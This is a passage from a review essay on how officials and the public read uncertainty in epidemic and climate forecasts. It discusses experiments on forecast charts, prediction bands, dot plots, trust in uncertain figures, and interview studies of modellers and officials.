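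Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's position, and their answers did stay further from the models than those of the other policymakers. Finally, the policymakers may have doubted that emissions would follow the specified path and answered with what they expected to happen instead. If so, they confused a scenario with a forecast, as happened at the CDC's Ebola briefing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

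The chart with a dot for every model reduced the inertia. Policymakers who saw it were more likely to move each probability towards the models' figure, apparently by 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the analysis. They did not rate this chart as significantly more credible than the others, so greater trust probably doesn't explain the difference. The result is fragile, because it was significant on only one of the team's measures of movement, and the distance measure above showed no significant benefit. The students responded about equally to all three charts, so either policymakers read charts differently from students or the effect was partly due to chance.

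Several features of the study may not carry over to epidemics. Climate negotiators defend national positions in a decades-old debate, whereas a health official facing a new virus may have no firm opinion to protect. The negotiators in Paris will not learn soon whether the models were right, but an official who receives weekly forecasts can check them and adjust. The policymakers also saw one chart once and could not question a modeller. The finding that experienced officials may revise their beliefs less than students do seems more likely to transfer than the size of their revisions or the advantage of one chart.

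### Bets on unknown odds

Officials may understand a forecast's uncertainty and still dislike it. Economists call a preference for known over unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested for this in 80 policymakers (43 of them negotiators) from 49 countries at the same conference, and later in 189 university students.

The policymakers chose between urns of red and black balls. They picked a colour for each urn and decided which urn to bet on, with a prize of €50 for a correct bet (one policymaker in 50, drawn at random, played for real money). One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. The researchers compared it with three others:

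| Alternative to the 50:50 urn | Policymakers preferring 50:50 | Policymakers indifferent | Policymakers preferring the alternative | Students preferring 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides whether all balls are red or all black | 30% | 51% | 19% | 17% |
| One expert says all balls are red, another says all are black | 51% | 29% | 20% | 62% |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 58% | 28% | 15% | 70% |

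The policymakers had no financial reason to prefer the 50:50 urn, because tossing a coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning with any urn, whatever it contains. Even so, most avoided the urn with the unknown mix, and about half avoided the one on which experts disagreed.

Some people may avoid the unknown mix because they can't combine two stages of chance in their heads. Only half of the policymakers treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to the 50:50 urn, compared with 71% of the students, although the arithmetic is simple. But 22 of the 46 policymakers who avoided the unknown mix were indifferent to the coin toss, so they could apparently handle two stages of chance and just disliked not knowing the odds. Avoiding the unknown mix was more closely associated with avoiding the disagreeing experts, which 34 of the 46 also did.

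Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational. Berger and Bosetti cite critics who argue that it can lead people to refuse useful information, and defenders who reply that people are entitled to admit they lack the information to assign a probability. Either way, a computer program that combined the probabilities correctly would not necessarily change people's choices.

Betting on the urn with two experts resembles an official's choice when modelling teams contradict each other. The experiment suggests that many officials would prefer a measure with well-known effects to one whose effects the modellers dispute, even if the average estimates were equal. It doesn't predict whether they would act early or wait, because closing schools and leaving them open may both have disputed consequences, and because a €50 bet doesn't involve the fear of being blamed.

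### How people misread a band

Forecasters usually show uncertainty as a shaded band. In *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021), 29 of the 48 COVID-19 forecast charts that showed uncertainty used prediction intervals. Readers make at least two kinds of mistake with these intervals.

People can mistake the shape of a forecast's uncertainty band for a property of the danger itself. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, describe the US National Hurricane Center's map, which shows a cone with a 66% chance of containing the storm's path. The cone widens because the path becomes harder to predict, but people think that the storm will grow. Training does not correct this misunderstanding, but drawing a set of possible paths instead of a cone does.

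People can also treat the edge of the band as a hard limit, as if everything inside were a threat and everything outside were impossible. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) shows how this affects decisions. The experiment asked Americans to play the operator of a power line circuit that could start a wildfire if the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. Participants saw a wind forecast with a band and decided whether to switch the circuit off. A correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on when the wind was too strong cost 10 cents.

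If p is the chance of too strong a wind, leaving the circuit on earns 5(1 − p) − 10p cents on average, and switching it off earns 5p − 2. The two are equal when p is 35%. Earlier experiments with a similar task had found that people were more cautious when they saw a 95% band than when they saw a 50% band. Fygenson and colleagues suggest that people may simply check whether the band crosses the 50-mile line. The upper edge of a 50% band leaves a 25% chance of a higher value, but the upper edge of a 95% band leaves only 2.5%. The rule therefore gives different answers for the same forecast:

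| Chance of too strong a wind | Average earnings, circuit on | Average earnings, circuit off | Does the 50% band cross the line? | Does the 95% band cross the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.85 cents | −1.95 cents | No | No |
| 10% | 3.5 cents | −1.5 cents | No | Yes |
| 30% | 0.5 cents | −0.5 cents | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | −2.5 cents | 0.5 cents | Yes | Yes |

Someone who follows the rule does fairly well with the 50% band, but with the 95% band they switch the power off when the risk is 10%, even though that risk was worth taking.

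This doesn't make 50% bands better in general. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. A hospital for which running out of beds is four times as costly as preparing extra ones should prepare when the risk of running out exceeds 25%, which is the chance of exceeding the upper edge of a central 50% band. If running out is 40 times as costly, the threshold is 2.5%, which corresponds to the upper edge of a 95% band. A forecaster who chooses the width of the band may therefore unintentionally decide how cautious some readers will be. Forecasters could avoid this by stating the probability of exceeding capacity, provided they calculate it from whole simulated epidemics and not from daily percentiles.

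According to *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), adding a line at the mean also slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (2026), Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues observed that people who saw several forecasts on one chart relied on accidental features, such as where lines crossed.

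### Dots and separate forecasts

Replacing the uncertainty band with something people can count may help them judge probabilities. A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as, say, 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. If a hospital has 350 beds and three dots lie above 350, readers can see that the chance of needing more beds is 15%, even if they don't know what a percentile is.

*When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced these dot plots to show predictions of when a bus would arrive. The dots modestly reduced the variation in people's probability estimates, which was about 1.15 times as large with a smooth curve of the same forecast. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several later evaluations in which dot plots supported better statistical judgements than intervals did. However, a dot plot shows only one quantity, such as the number of beds needed at the peak, so it can't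 show the course of an epidemic on its own.

The main alternative to showing a forecast over time as a band is to draw several forecasts as separate lines. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested this with real forecasts of weekly American COVID-19 deaths, described to participants only as deaths from "a type of disease". In the first experiment, 695 Americans saw one of seven kinds of chart. They clicked on the number of deaths they expected in four weeks and on the range they considered possible, then learned the outcome and rated their surprise from 0 to 100.

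| Chart | Average error (pixels on the chart) | Participants' ranges containing the outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight representative forecasts | 78 | 60% | 38 |
| All forecasts (24 to 44 lines) | 93 | 52% | 47 |
| Interval | 96 | 37% | 53 |
| Mean only | 97 | 16% | 57 |

These figures are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the published statistical model. People who saw an interval gave ranges about as wide as those of people who saw all the forecasts, but their ranges contained the outcome less often. People who saw only the mean gave much narrower ranges. They seem to have assumed some uncertainty that the chart did not show, but too little.

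The researchers had tested the chart with eight forecasts seven weeks after the other charts and on a younger group, so they ran a second experiment with 389 people. Showing eight forecasts again produced smaller errors than showing all of them. The reduction was 11%, which was barely significant, compared with 16% in the first experiment. Surprise fell by about nine points in both experiments.

The choice of forecasts probably favored the separate lines. The researchers chose five dates to cover different relationships between forecasts and outcomes. The forecasts contrasted with the outcome on three dates and agreed with it on only one, and the remaining date had an outlier. A chart that keeps unusual forecasts visible has an advantage when the usual ones are wrong. In an ordinary week, it might draw attention to a forecast that deserves little weight.

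Showing forecasts as separate lines may also affect how dangerous an epidemic looks. In the 2022 study of risk perceptions, Padilla and colleagues asked 1,199 Californians in October 2020 to rate the risk of COVID-19 to themselves and others on seven-point scales, before and after looking at a chart of deaths in California. The average rating rose by 0.14 points among those who saw 35 forecasts, 0.13 among those who saw six, and 0.09 among those who saw a 95% interval. It hardly changed among those who saw a 50% interval. But it also rose by 0.13 among people who saw only past deaths, so the forecasts may have contributed little.

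When the team repeated the experiment in December, with deaths rising steeply, six forecasts raised the average rating by 0.41, compared with 0.26 for a 50% interval and 0.21 for no forecast. These are small changes on a seven-point scale. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the people who became more worried also became better informed.

The choice between weekly and total deaths made at least as much difference as the display of uncertainty. In October, weekly deaths in California were falling, but total deaths could only rise. People who saw total deaths became more worried, while those who saw weekly deaths generally did not. In December, both lines rose in California, and charts of weekly deaths also increased concern. Participants apparently responded to the slope of the line. A chart with carefully calibrated intervals could therefore still mislead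 people, depending on whether it shows weekly or total deaths.

Showing forecasts separately does not always make people follow the models more closely, and the results are too mixed to support a general rule about showing individual models. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022), a study of trust in COVID-19 charts, describes an experiment by Leffrang and a colleague in which participants estimated hospital admissions before and after seeing a forecast. Those who saw a set of separate curves moved less towards the forecast than those who saw a single line or a 95% interval. In Paris, showing every model seemed to have the opposite effect on policymakers and had no clear effect on students. Separate forecasts reveal disagreement, which some readers may take as a sign that the modellers are being open and others as a sign that they don't know.

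### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty makes the public lose trust, as officials sometimes fear. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

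The wording plausibly matters because a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty" leaves readers to guess whether the number could be off by a few per cent or is worthless. A range shows how far off it could be and suggests that somebody has measured the uncertainty. However, these experiments used facts such as immigration figures. Unlike people following epidemic forecasts, their readers would not soon see a new number that contradicted the old one.

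Kreps and Kriner studied that situation in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), using five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal could shrink that gain or turn it into a loss. An experiment that measures trust immediately after people read a forecast will therefore miss part of the harm from playing down uncertainty.

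How a revision looks to readers may help reconcile the two studies. A health agency that forecasts 300 admissions and changes this to 400 the next week appears to have been wrong, but if it first said 200 to 450, the new figure is within the range people were told to expect. The surprise ratings in *Striking a Balance* only partly support this explanation. People who saw only the mean were more surprised by the outcome than people who saw all the forecasts, but so were people who saw each week's forecasts drawn as a smooth distribution. A range also protects trust only if it is wide enough. Australia's intervals in early 2022 were too narrow, and outcomes outside a published range could look worse than a missed best guess.

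Yang et al. (2024) tracked trust over time in three experiments with simulated forecasts of American presidential elections. They varied the candidates' chances and who won, and compared four displays. Participants came to trust text summaries and quantile dot plots most, though supporters of different parties reacted differently. Elections are a useful comparison because people say that the forecast failed when a candidate with a 30% chance wins, and epidemic forecasters face the same problem more often.

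Trust in a chart is a poor guide to how well people understand it. In the 2022 trust study, Padilla and colleagues showed American COVID-19 forecasts to 1,299 people in three experiments. When the charts showed separate forecasts, trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at six to nine. People trusted a 95% interval or a single line more than most of the charts with several forecasts. But the interval also led to the most wrong answers about whether deaths would increase, decrease or stay the same over the next two weeks. That finding needs more tests, because the two experiments behind it used forecasts from a single date, and an interval that misleads people in one week could lead them to the right answer in another.

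In the third experiment, the team showed participants the same chart but told some that its band was a 99% interval and others that it was a 95%, 50% or 25% interval. Trust stayed high even for the lower percentages. The researchers call this disproportionate, but a forecaster can honestly give a 25% interval, and saying that three outcomes in four will fall outside it is no reason for distrust. People would be wrong to plan as if the outcome were likely to fall inside, but trust ratings don't measure whether they would do so.

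Other results also show that people don't always perform better with the charts they trust more. In the second experiment of *Striking a Balance*, some people used a chart that grouped similar forecasts into paths, while others saw all the forecasts. The first group's ranges contained the outcome more often, partly because they were wider. That group was also less surprised, but rated its chart as less trustworthy. *Vistrust* (2023), a large online study that used COVID-19 and crop disease charts, also found that complex charts can lower trust. An agency that chose the chart people said they trusted most could end up with one that informs them badly.

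### From understanding to choice

People who read a chart correctly may still choose badly, or reasonably choose differently from one another, so experiments on choice need a task with a known best answer. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) used decisions about catching a bus. With dot plots, the quality of people's decisions had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than without uncertainty information. Curves showing the cumulative probability of arrival did nearly as well. Both did better than text, whose effect depended on which probability it stated. This is good evidence that showing uncertainty can improve choices, although people learn quickly from missing a bus, and few officials face the same epidemic decision dozens of times.

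People also use information that a prediction interval leaves out. In the wind experiments, Fygenson and colleagues added a note that the forecasters had high or low confidence in their forecast. The 923 participants in the three experiments had no instructions for combining the note with the interval, but it could still change their decisions. Some symbols and colours worked about as well as words. Modelers could use such a note to warn officials about structural uncertainty, for instance when a model assumes that no new variant will arrive.

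Heeding the note could not have raised a participant's earnings on average, because the researchers used the percentages behind the chart to set how often the wind exceeded the limit, regardless of the note. In a real epidemic, heeding such a note would help only if the modellers' confidence were a good guide to their accuracy, and the scored forecasts give reason to doubt that.

In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (2025), Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff asked about 300 Americans to advise hypothetical friends deciding whether to send their child back to school. The friends would accept the risk if there were fewer than 300 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people. Participants saw ten forecasts from CDC's modelling teams, an ensemble of the ten, or both.

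People understood all the displays well, but those who saw only the ten forecasts answered differently from those who saw only the ensemble. The difference seemed to come from the outliers, which were all unusually high. People who saw both displays gave similar answers whichever they had seen first. If a website shows the ensemble and puts the individual forecasts behind a link, readers who never click may therefore reach a different conclusion from those who do. Yang and colleagues recommend making sure that decision makers receive and understand both. The experiment doesn't establish which group gave better advice, because a high outlier may be a useful warning or the product of a bad model.

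There is also some evidence that experts may delay action when they see separate forecasts. Yang and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Demeritt and others in which flood experts who saw a set of individual forecasts were more likely to "wait and see" before ordering an evacuation. Waiting is sensible if a better forecast will arrive in time, but when an epidemic is growing exponentially, a week's delay can do more harm than the extra information prevents.

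### Chart advice and the tests behind it

Modellers now have published advice on how to draw their charts. Hadley, Holliman and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy*, combine research on human vision with earlier recommendations from people who make or use epidemic models. They advise modellers to keep charts simple, represent the main idea faithfully, and use measures that matter for the policy. Much of this is sensible whatever experiments find, but the evidence for particular recommendations is uneven:

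| Recommendation | Evidence from the experiments above |
|---|---|
| Keep charts simple | Simple charts earned more trust, but an interval led to more wrong answers about the trend than separate forecasts did |
| Avoid overlaid charts | Eight forecasts on one chart worked better than 24 to 44, and better than an interval |
| Use measures that matter for the policy | Switching between weekly and total deaths changed how much risk people saw |
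| Show policy options side by side | None of the experiments compared this with another layout |
| Keep the same format every week | None of the experiments tested it |
| Consider interactive charts, with care | People who saw one of two available displays answered differently from people who saw both |

Eight forecasts worked better than several dozen, which supports making charts easy to read, with few lines and clear labels. But the experiments also give reason not to simplify a chart by leaving out the disagreement between models. Hadley and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that an unlikely but very harmful outcome may deserve more prominence than an average curve with a band around it.

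The evidence that officials prefer simple charts and side-by-side options comes largely from interviews, such as those in Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*. Interviews can identify charts that officials find confusing or irrelevant and may therefore not use. But the trust experiments show why preferences are not enough for choosing a chart, since people may like one because it hides complications they need to know about.

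Randomised experiments with public health officials appear to be very rare, if any exist. Hadley and colleagues describe the earlier work with policymakers on epidemic charts as interviews and surveys, and present an experiment only as a hypothetical design. The newer experiments by Fygenson, Yang and their colleagues recruited members of the public. Fygenson and colleagues defend using the public to compare one display with another, but do not assume that experts and the public have the same baseline behaviour. In the Paris study, the chart that seemed to influence policymakers made no clear difference to students, which is a reason for caution in applying results from one group to another.

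In Hadley and colleagues' proposed experiment, officials would look at pairs of charts, say which they found easier, and summarise each as if briefing a colleague. Researchers could then score the summaries for accuracy to test whether officials can pass on a model's results correctly, which most experiments ignore. The summaries would not show whether officials would make better decisions. To test that, researchers could add a choice, such as how many beds to open, with stated penalties for opening too many or too few, and use simulated epidemics for which they know the true probabilities.

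## What users of models report and what they are shown

Few randomised experiments on charts have involved health officials, but researchers have surveyed and interviewed many officials about what they received, what they found difficult, and what made them trust a forecast.

### A survey in 46 countries

In *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had contributed to COVID-19 policy discussions, either in meetings or by supplying evidence. Of the 143 who enrolled, 105 reported involvement at national, sub-national or local level, across 46 countries. The researchers also interviewed 13 people and analysed the 11 interviews with those who had dealt with forecasts.

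In answer to one question, respondents said what gave them confidence in a forecast. The table groups their answers by the income level of the country they worked in.

| Source of confidence | High income (25 people) | Upper-middle income (12) | Lower-middle income (35) | Low income (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Direct contact with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
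| Explicit presentation of uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |

Explicit uncertainty mattered to 28 of the 37 respondents in the two richer groups, but to only 15 of the 48 in the two poorer ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though the figures for single groups are imprecise. The 23% for low-income countries is three people out of 13, and even if those 13 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 50%.

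Christen and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and a conference on disease modelling, so their sample probably included more people who knew modellers than a random sample of officials would have. This may have inflated the share who said that knowing the modellers gave them confidence. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed politicians' views because they focused on people who supply politicians with evidence.

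Respondents in poorer countries received uncertainty ranges far less often than respondents in richer countries did, which may be why they valued the ranges less as a source of confidence. Based on their interviews, Christen and colleagues suggest another reason, that people in poorer countries judged a forecast by its source and by the experts who explained it. Both explanations may be true.

The researchers conclude that confidence often rested more on personal familiarity and institutional credibility than on statistics, particularly in poorer countries. The survey only partly supports this. Respondents in richer countries mentioned direct contact with modellers more often than those in poorer ones. In high-income countries, about as many people valued explicit uncertainty as valued direct contact, so they apparently wanted both.

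The paper's abstract appears to contain a mistake. It states that 47% of respondents in the two poorer groups of countries said their colleagues did not understand the modelling method, against 3% in high-income countries. The detailed results give 32% for low-income countries, 22% for lower-middle-income countries and 15% for high-income countries. The 3% is the share of respondents in high-income countries who said they did not understand the method themselves. The 47% looks like the sum of the corresponding figures for the two poorer groups, 26% and 21%, but the correct combined share is 17 of 69 people, or 25%. About a quarter of respondents in these two groups combined also said their colleagues did not understand the method.

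Reported understanding of the method differs less between richer and poorer countries than the abstract suggests, at least when respondents judged their colleagues. In high-income countries, five of the 33 respondents said colleagues did not understand the method, but only one said they did not understand it themselves. The survey may have attracted unusually expert people, or people may notice ignorance more easily in others than in themselves.

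In high-income countries, the most common complaint, cited by 30% of respondents, was that forecasts were not relevant to their situation. In upper-middle-income countries, it was that forecasts arrived too late. These complaints had little to do with understanding, so a program that helped experts reason about uncertainty would not solve either problem.

Several interviewees wanted simple answers. One policymaker described the typical decision as binary, such as whether to order more tests. A senior official in Iceland said that decision makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". A modeller could answer that question by giving a probability for each of the three outcomes. People who want simple answers can still handle uncertainty. The Icelandic official understood chance variation well, and explained that foreign models were hard to apply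 because Iceland's case counts were so small that they jumped up and down "like a sawtooth".

Other interviewees held more questionable views. A policymaker in Madagascar said that timely data would have prevented any forecasting problems. Late data were no doubt a serious obstacle, but Castro and colleagues found that forecasts can vary widely even when the data are clean. An interviewee from an international organisation considered labels such as "high certainty" more intuitive than statistics. In experiments, however, admitting uncertainty in words reduced public trust more than giving a numerical range did.

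### How doubts get lost on the way to the user

Users may be unaware of uncertainty because modellers play it down. For *Wrong, but Useful* (2013), Christley, Mort and colleagues interviewed 24 scientists, officials and advisers and analysed scientific papers and official reports. Most of the material on modelling concerned the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in British livestock, when models supported culling animals on farms next to infected ones.

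The modellers worried that officials would ignore them if they were candid about their doubts. One said, "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start." Another asked how hard to push advice that seemed good and important but might be wrong.

Modellers also described uncertainty differently to different audiences. One scientific paper reported that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A year later, a report that shared an author with that paper reviewed the government's use of models and concluded that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use.

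Another paper on the 2001 epidemic did list seven kinds of uncertainty, but only in an online supplement. The first, how easily sheep and cattle catch and transmit the disease, covers at least four unknown quantities. The main text described the government's farm data as offering "an unusual opportunity" for research, but according to the supplement, the data probably overstated the number of sheep in Wales. A modeller also told the interviewers that the recorded coordinates could place a farm in the middle of the North Sea.

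Here the modellers left known doubts out of the documents that officials were most likely to read. This differs from Thorén and Gerlee's "uncertainty domestication", which concerns what modellers leave out of the model itself.

Officials and other users mostly relied on the modellers to judge a model's quality. One did not think much about uncertain inputs and assumed that scientists had checked the model. Another wanted to know that the data were good but settled for assurances. The same user also asked modellers not to make assumptions about the disease, which is impossible because every model needs them. This request is the clearest sign in these interviews that a user misunderstood what a model is.

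A third user explained that uncertainty matters less when officials have already made a decision and want evidence to support it. This may be a poor use of evidence, but it isn't a failure to understand uncertainty, because a model's uncertainty hardly matters if the model has little influence on the decision.

The interviews show that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. Christley and colleagues were studying disease control in general, and some interviewees discussed modelling only briefly. The foot-and-mouth cull was also unusually controversial, which may have made modellers more defensive.

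### The certainty trough

The contrast between doubtful modellers and trusting users fits an idea that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed in a history of nuclear missile guidance and revisited in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). People who build a technology have many doubts about it because they know the guesses and compromises behind it. People who use or promote it without building it see mainly the finished product and doubt it least. Doubt rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology or prefer an alternative. A graph of doubt against distance from the builders therefore dips in the middle, where the users are.

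If this holds for epidemic models, the officials and advisers who work with them should have fewer doubts than either the modellers or outside critics. Some of the foot-and-mouth material fits this pattern. David King, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had projected "what the outcome would be" under different control measures. A scientific paper said more cautiously that the model could be used to "explore the expected impact" of those measures. Outside critics argued that the data were too poor for anyone to use the models for prediction. But King was defending a policy in public, so he may have kept any doubts to himself.

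Christley and colleagues point out that some of the users they interviewed wanted to know more about a model's uncertainty, unlike the users in MacKenzie's case. The modellers were also much more open about their doubts in interviews than in their papers, so an official who read only the papers could easily have concluded that the modellers had few.

McCaw and Plank, who led modelling groups in Australia and New Zealand during COVID-19, recall that some officials and advisers who were new to modelling treated models as crystal balls, while others dismissed every model as too simple or too dependent on assumptions. Both modellers believe that policymakers came to understand much better over time how to use models appropriately. If their impression of their audience is right, working with modellers made the first group more sceptical and the second less so, whereas the certainty trough implies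 that regular users become too trusting.

The certainty trough also only compares how much doubt each group has, so it can't show whether any group has the right amount. Modellers may doubt their models more than officials do and still be overconfident, as most of the teams that forecast American COVID-19 deaths were. A proper test would be to ask modellers, officials and critics how likely the same forecasts were to miss by a given amount, then compare their answers with the outcomes. The interview studies did not do this, so they can't show whether the users' trust was excessive.

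### What Canadian dashboards displayed

Researchers can check directly what information was available, without relying on people's memories. *Uncertainty displays in pandemic dashboards* (Tessema, Shahezian and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 Canadian COVID-19 dashboards, web pages that present current data in charts and tables. One dashboard displayed uncertainty graphically and one gave a numerical estimate of it. Twenty-nine mentioned uncertainty in words, often in a note about reporting delays, but none explained how readers should take it into account.

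Only one of the 69 dashboards was designed for forecasting. The audit mostly covers data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, which are also uncertain, but it provides little evidence of how modellers presented their forecasts to officials. Only two dashboards were labelled as being for health professionals and 16 as being for the general public, while most of the others had no stated audience. Health agencies may also have had internal dashboards that the researchers could not see.

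The global survey suggests that many officials received ranges. When asked about the forecast measures they used, 71% of respondents in high-income countries and 92% in upper-middle-income countries selected uncertainty bounds. The survey paper describes this question in some places as being about what people received and in others as being about what they valued, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Even so, officials probably saw more uncertainty than the public dashboards displayed.

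Tessema and colleagues report that the two reviewers who independently examined some of the audit's dashboards agreed on most individual ratings, and that a third reviewer resolved the differences. The first two reviewers' average Cohen's kappa on the key questions was only 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. But kappa can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two reviewers examine 33 dashboards and each finds a single display of uncertainty, but on different dashboards. They agree on 31 of the 33, or 94%, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

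A more serious concern is that the team used ChatGPT and a web-scraping tool to collect information from 30 of the dashboards. The tool may have missed charts that appear only when a page has fully loaded, although team members checked the results by hand. More than one dashboard could therefore have displayed uncertainty, but such displays would be common only if the tool had missed a great many of them.

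Tessema and colleagues suggest that designers may have feared confusing the public, or that common dashboard software made advanced displays difficult. The software can't be the whole explanation, because typing a range next to a number requires no special display.

### Who explains the model to the minister

A decision maker may not see a range that appears in a modeller's report. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 modellers and 12 scientific advisers or officials from 13 countries and jurisdictions about their work during COVID-19. In some places the modellers explained their own results to the government, while in others an intermediary did.

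In Britain, the civil servants who supported the modelling group SPI-M-O had considerable modelling experience. They agreed slide headings with Cabinet Office officials so that policymakers who read only the headings would understand the implications. In South Korea, research teams sent their results to the government without discussing them with one another, and an infectious-disease specialist who was not a modeller interpreted the results. Hadley and colleagues stress that the message must also stay intact each time it is retold further up in government.

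Interviewees with similar experiences tended to come from countries with similar modelling capacity and similar links between modellers and government. These factors mattered more than a country's region or income, which suggests that the income groups in the global survey may partly reflect differences in organisation. The researchers saw no single best arrangement, though isolated teams in Uganda and South Korea struggled to find support. These patterns are tentative because most countries had only two interviewees. The study also excluded countries whose governments made little or no use of models, so it can't show whether poor relationships were the reason.

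Interviewees gave 20 answers when asked about their biggest mistake, and only a few were about understanding uncertainty. One regretted letting policymakers express more certainty than the models justified, and another had not invested enough in teaching people about the limitations of models. Others mentioned relying on a single model, lacking money, or working only with the health ministry. Some had leaned too far towards the worst case, while others had underestimated deaths or played down a model's predictions, so urging everyone to be more cautious about models would not have prevented all of these mistakes.

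Accounts from individual countries show what close cooperation can add:

- **Local knowledge.** Hughes, Ragonnet and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 collaborative modelling for policy response in the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam*, describe how modellers noticed an odd pattern in reported deaths in the Philippines. Local health experts traced it to reporting delays and difficulties in classifying the cause of death.
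- **A better question.** New Zealand officials asked modellers about the risk from travellers arriving from Australia without quarantine. According to McCaw and Plank, building the model revealed a bigger danger: the freed quarantine rooms might go to travellers from countries with far more infections.
- **Relevant options.** In Victoria, Scott and colleagues modelled a measure only if existing data could not settle its merits, public health staff thought it reasonable, and the government was seriously considering it.

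A program that processed a finished model's output could not have provided any of these benefits. But cooperation did not remove the uncertainty. In South-East Asia, officials often needed results within days, and Hughes and colleagues admit that this left too little time to fully explore how different model structures would have changed the projections. Even officials who understood statistics well could not have worked out that uncertainty from the results.

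Israel had many modelling groups, and in *The role of models in the covid-19 pandemic*, the statistician Yoav Benjamini speculates that the resulting "cacophony" reduced their influence on national leaders. The article also warns that leaders may choose experts who already agree with them. Several independent models reveal more uncertainty than one, but they also make it easier for a leader to pick a convenient answer. Doron Gazit, one of the Israeli modellers, found that policymakers needed hard numbers, and supplied them for a range of assumptions from optimistic to pessimistic.

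Good relationships between modellers and decision makers take time to build and are easy to lose. *Translation of Real-Time Infectious Disease Modeling into Routine Public Health Practice* (Muscatello, Chughtai and colleagues, 2017) reported on a workshop with 29 participants from Australian government, defence, general practice and universities. It found that people responding to epidemics underused models and poorly understood their potential. By 2020, Australian modellers were advising the government every week. In the survey *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, European modellers also reported frequent two-way contact with decision makers during COVID-19. Yet by the time Hadley and colleagues conducted their interviews, New Zealand and South Africa had failed to find long-term funding, and their formal modelling committees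 had closed.

### Minds, materials or relationships

A minister might treat a worst-case scenario as a forecast because they don't understand the difference, because the slide omitted the scenario's assumptions, or because nobody in the room could explain them. Someone interviewed years later could make the same complaint in all three cases, that the minister misunderstood the model.

The best evidence of a gap comes from the materials users are shown, because researchers can inspect them directly. Public dashboards rarely quantified uncertainty, and the foot-and-mouth modellers put important doubts in a supplement. The evidence about what users understand is weaker. About a quarter of the survey's respondents in poorer countries said they did not understand the modelling method, but someone can make good use of a weather forecast without knowing how the model works. People who misread a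 prediction interval usually don't realize it, so they can't report the mistake.

Respondents often named relationships with modellers as a reason for trusting forecasts. In low-income countries, 62% of respondents gained confidence from knowing the modellers' earlier work, while only 38% mentioned the accuracy of their past forecasts. Knowing a modeller well could lead an official to use a good model they would otherwise ignore, or to rely too much on a bad one. Interviews about whether people trusted and used models can't distinguish between these effects.

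The global survey also relied on memory. It ran from September 2024 to March 2025, more than four years after the first COVID-19 decisions, when respondents already knew how the epidemic had turned out. Christen and colleagues suggest collecting answers during an outbreak or a simulation exercise, such as WHO's Polaris exercise, which tested an international emergency workforce. In an exercise, researchers could also keep every chart that officials received and immediately ask them what it meant. If officials misread clear ranges even with a modeller there to answer questions, this would support the Calgary engineers' claim about human limitations. If the mistakes disappeared when the modeller joined the meeting, a health agency might do better to hire someone who can explain models than to buy a program.

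## Records of real outbreaks: how officials handled uncertain models

Inquiries into past outbreaks have reconstructed meetings where officials had to act on uncertain advice, often with the experts present. The investigators used memos, minutes, diaries and interviews, but witnesses gave much of their testimony after they knew how the outbreak had ended. A response can go wrong because a model is wrong, because advisers describe its uncertainty badly, because officials misunderstand a clear description, or because they understand it but choose badly. The Calgary engineers' claim about human limitations mainly concerns misunderstanding.

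### The odds nobody stated in 1976

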